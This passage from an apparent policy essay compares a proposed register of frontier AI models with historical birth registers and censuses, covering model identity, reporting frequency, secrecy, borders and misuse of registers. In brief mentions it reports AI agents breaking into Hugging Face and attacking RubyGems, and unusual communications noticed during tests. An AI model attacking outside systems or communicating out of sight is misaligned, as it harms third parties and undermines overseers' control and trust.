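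McKernon and colleagues note that a company could register all its models as one family to save paperwork. They propose holding the whole family to the strictest requirements that any member triggers, and requiring a new family for any model released more than two years after the first entry.

Epoch AI counts a model and its variants only once. It expected the EU not to regulate fine-tuned versions separately unless they significantly changed the risk, so someone would have to judge how much a version had changed it.

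Under European law, a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that sorts hospital patients, becomes legally new after a "substantial modification" and needs another assessment. But Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. In his example, a company offers face-recognition systems to two airports. Both systems use the same open models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. The authorities consider them the same product, but the company disagrees.

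*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes defining a model narrowly as its trained parameters and their architecture. This would make register entries easier to tell apart, but it leaves out the safety filters that companies put around a model. A company could switch off a filter without changing the registered model, even though users could then do more harm with the model.

Technical tools may help officials tell model versions apart. *FLIPS* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint a model and flag new versions, and compares the fingerprints to licence plates, which are easy to tamper with but good enough for most purposes. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to infer which models in a family were fine-tuned from which others. But the method assumes that no model in the family is missing, and officials can't assume that if their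 register is incomplete.

Victorian registrars sometimes had to decide whether a case counted as a birth, as with stillborn children, but such cases were a small share of the total. An AI official could have to decide whether almost every release counts as a new model, which makes an AI register harder to keep.

### Months instead of decades

A census every ten years was frequent enough for most purposes because populations change slowly. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it roughly did after 2020, the largest training runs become about 3,000 times bigger in five years, which is half the interval between censuses.

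In this respect an AI register has to work like a civil register, with a report for each event. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), developers who sign it must send the AI Office a report on a model with systemic risk by the time they put it on the market, and update the office within five days of a confirmed change. They must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

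The pace of AI development makes reporting harder. An office that took seven years to process its returns, as the American census clerks did after 1880, would be describing obsolete models. But a few dozen returns don't need many clerks, and officials can correct a bad form within months, whereas the Swedish clergy had to use theirs until the printed stock ran out.

### Who already has the information

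The Swedish clergy and the English Poor Law officers knew the families in their districts but were not members of those families, whereas the people who know most about an unreleased model work for the company that has to report it.

Accurate returns are easier to get for compute than for a census, because an engineer can read a training run's compute from company records, while a Victorian mother might not be sure of her own age. Independent returns are harder to get, because the engineer's employer decides what to send. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications during tests in May 2026 but let the training continue. Nobody outside the company could have noticed them, whereas a neighbour or midwife could notice a birth.

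A cloud provider is the nearest equivalent to the midwife at a birth, but it sees the hardware and not the model. An employee can describe both through the AI Office's whistleblower channel, though at some risk to their career. On balance, these limits make an AI register harder to check than a register of births.

### What a company gains by registering

By the early twentieth century, Americans needed birth certificates for more and more purposes, such as starting school, getting a job or claiming a pension. By contrast, a company gains very little from joining an AI register beyond avoiding a fine.

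Governments could change that quickly. Belfield suggests that companies be allowed to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of AI agents with a check built into the software that supervises them. If another company's agent had no valid registration, the software would refuse to pass messages to or from it. The check would work much like the English burial certificate.

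Registration gives companies less than it gave families, so an AI register is harder to establish at first. But a legislature can attach a benefit to registration with a single law, whereas birth certificates took decades to become useful. Brazil's government provoked a revolt when it tried a similar shortcut by requiring a birth certificate for baptism, though AI companies would be more likely to challenge such a law in court.

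### Secrecy and the motive to conceal

A census office can usually protect individuals by publishing only totals. Totals protect AI developers much less because there are so few of them. Suppose a register covers three developers and reports that they used 6 × 10^26 FLOP between them last quarter. A developer that used 2 × 10^26 knows that its two rivals together used 4 × 10^26. If one rival has published its own figure, the developer can subtract it to find the other's.

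Secrecy also makes it difficult to tell whether the reporting system works. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, formerly the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. The notice may have come after the blog post, or Benifei may not have known about it.

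Most Victorian families who failed to register a baby were not hiding the birth, but AI companies have stronger motives to stay silent. McKernon and colleagues mention the time that reporting takes and the wish to avoid further regulation. A company may also want to keep its plans from competitors or avoid disclosing an embarrassing incident. Cornelißen notes that in September researchers revealed an attack that OpenAI's agents had made in May on RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers.

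A large training run is harder to hide than a birth because it involves many employees, a great deal of electricity and often a cloud provider. Companies also want customers to know about the models they sell. The motive to conceal is therefore a serious problem mainly for models that a company keeps to itself, but officials have the most trouble finding those models by other means.

### Borders

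It is harder to decide which government should register an AI model than which registrar must record a birth, because a birth happens in only one district. A company in California might train a model in Texas and sell it in France, while a programmer in Brazil publishes a modified copy. Several governments could claim jurisdiction over that model, or each could assume that another had registered it. England had a small version of this problem in 1837, in the places that belonged to no parish.

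McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's registrations, which would spare companies from filing the same facts several times. Belfield proposes an international agency that would certify each country's rules, and an agreement under which countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The import ban would give governments a reason to join, but only while a few friendly countries control the supply of chips.

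Borders make an AI register harder to run, though one advantage is that two countries with separate registers can compare them. Mutual recognition would reduce this advantage, because the second country would copy the first one's entry.

### Statistical societies and Epoch AI

The statistical societies of the 1830s closely resemble Epoch AI and similar groups, which also collect figures without the power to compel answers. But the societies mostly studied local conditions, while Epoch AI tries to count frontier models worldwide.

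To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed the releases of companies known to have enough hardware. It then searched benchmark rankings, including two that focus on Chinese models, and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Its wider database contains more than 3,700 models.

An AI register would be easier to check than the first English register because officials could compare it with Epoch AI's database, whereas England had no independent list of births. But officials have to keep the two lists separate. If they filled the register from Epoch AI's database, they could no longer use the database to check it. American registrars made the same mistake with the postmasters' lists.

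For the same reason, letting such a group run the official register would be unwise. *Law at the Speed of AI* says a government could appoint an accredited organisation to run it, provided the organisation was independent of every AI operator. McKernon and colleagues would have the government run the register itself and outsource as little as possible. Their arrangement leaves outside researchers free to find mistakes in the register.

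### Company, ship, aircraft and medicine registers

One objection to the whole comparison is that governments already keep registers much closer to what they need for AI. A medicine register lists products from a limited number of companies, and the law can keep an unregistered product off the market. A company register names a person who can accept legal papers. Ship and aircraft registers record each craft's identity, owner and nationality, and already cover objects that cross borders.

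Registers of medical devices and ships are better precedents for most of the registration form. American regulators give medical devices unique identifiers that distinguish models and versions, which is closer to an AI company's problem than anything on a birth certificate. Ship owners can choose to register in a country with lenient rules, a danger that census history does not show. AI companies might do the same if the choice of register determined which safety rules applied.

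Aviation and medicine show how industries came to accept oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that leaders of the American aviation industry supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. The United States required approval of medicines before sale only after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. AI companies could support oversight for commercial reasons, as aviation leaders did, or come under it only after a disaster.

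Product registers depend on checkpoints. An aircraft has to use an airport and a medicine has to reach a pharmacy, where someone can check whether it is registered. A model that a company uses only internally passes no such checkpoint. Birth registers had the same weakness, since a baby could live at home for years before anyone asked for a certificate. The officials who kept those registers therefore had to work out how to estimate how many births were missing.

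The failures of censuses and civil registers have also been measured over an unusually long period. Historians can trace England's coverage over forty years, for example. This makes them a better guide for an AI office to whether anyone is missing from its register, although the older product registers are more useful for deciding what to include on the form.

### When officials misuse a register

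States have also used complete and accurate registers to harm the people on them. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) examines the role of population data in human rights abuses. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* describes how officials in the Nazi-occupied Netherlands adapted the country's thorough population registration system to create registers of Jews and Roma. About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. The registers helped the occupiers find people, though they were not the only difference between these countries.

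American birth certificates had always recorded race, at first mainly for statistics. In 1924 Virginia's Racial Integrity Act banned most marriages between white people and anyone else, and Walter Plecker, the state registrar from 1914 to 1946, used birth records to enforce it. Pearson's *Birth Registration and the Administration of White Supremacy* describes how Plecker circulated a list of suspect surnames to doctors, clerks and school officials. When an old certificate described someone as white or Indian and Plecker disagreed, he attached a warning to the back.

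Schools expelled children based on Plecker's records. In 1930 he wrote to a father who had just registered his baby, asking about the mother's family and warning that the marriage might be illegal. The father had drawn this attention by obeying the registration law. Yet families who stayed off the register also suffered, because their children could have trouble proving their right to go to school or work. Pearson writes that racial classification "worked less to record the truth than to help produce it", since Plecker's entries became the evidence for later decisions.

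The risk is much smaller when the registrant is a company, which can hire lawyers, move its business or close down, and can't suffer personal harms such as expulsion from school. But an official could use the register to put pressure on companies the government dislikes, or attach a damaging label to a model without good evidence, as Plecker did to certificates. The American government did not need a register to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but a register would help officials decide which companies to threaten and what to threaten them with.

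Registering a company can also harm people. Chinese officials already refuse to register models that give unacceptable political answers, so the register restricts what the public can read. Some returns also contain information about individuals. New York asks private companies to name their larger owners, and McKernon and colleagues list a developer's major clients among the details a register could add. If later registers listed ordinary users, the danger would be much closer to the one in Virginia.

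McKernon and colleagues advise officials to collect only what they need for a stated purpose. Virginia's experience supports this, because the question about race was on the form long before Plecker found a new use for the answers. But a register with very few questions is less useful for safety, so a legislature has to restrict how officials may use the answers as well as what they may ask.

### Can an AI register skip the earlier steps?

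A government that wants to register AI developers now could reasonably ask why it should follow the usual order of a census first, then a statistical office, then a yearbook.

A census told officials how many people there were to register, and they needed an office to add up millions of entries by hand. Frontier developers are few enough to identify from the news, and one spreadsheet could hold all their returns. Satellite images and chip sales also provide outside evidence that Victorian registrars lacked. The Oxford demographer Edith Darin writes that satellites, mobile phones, social media and administrative registers are also changing how countries count people.

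Sweden's parish registers worked without a census or a statistical office, which is some evidence that a government could register frontier models before it has counted all AI compute. If it insisted on a full count first, several generations of models might go unrecorded.

Yet no member state in Europe's data centre scheme knew how many sites it had, even with modern technology and a well-known industry. The late starters of the nineteenth century saved time by copying others, but they still had to set up offices and do the counting.

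Remote evidence does not replace contact with the people who supply the returns. Darin wonders whether her work with digital data had undermined the relationships a census depends on, between enumerators and the people they count and between the state and its citizens. A satellite image can show that a data centre has grown, but an official who wants to know why must ask the company.

A government can probably skip the earlier steps if it only wants a list of large developers, since it can find nearly all of them without a census. It cannot skip those steps for models or training runs, because nobody outside the companies knows how many large runs took place last year. An official with 40 reports cannot tell whether they cover nearly all of the runs or only half.
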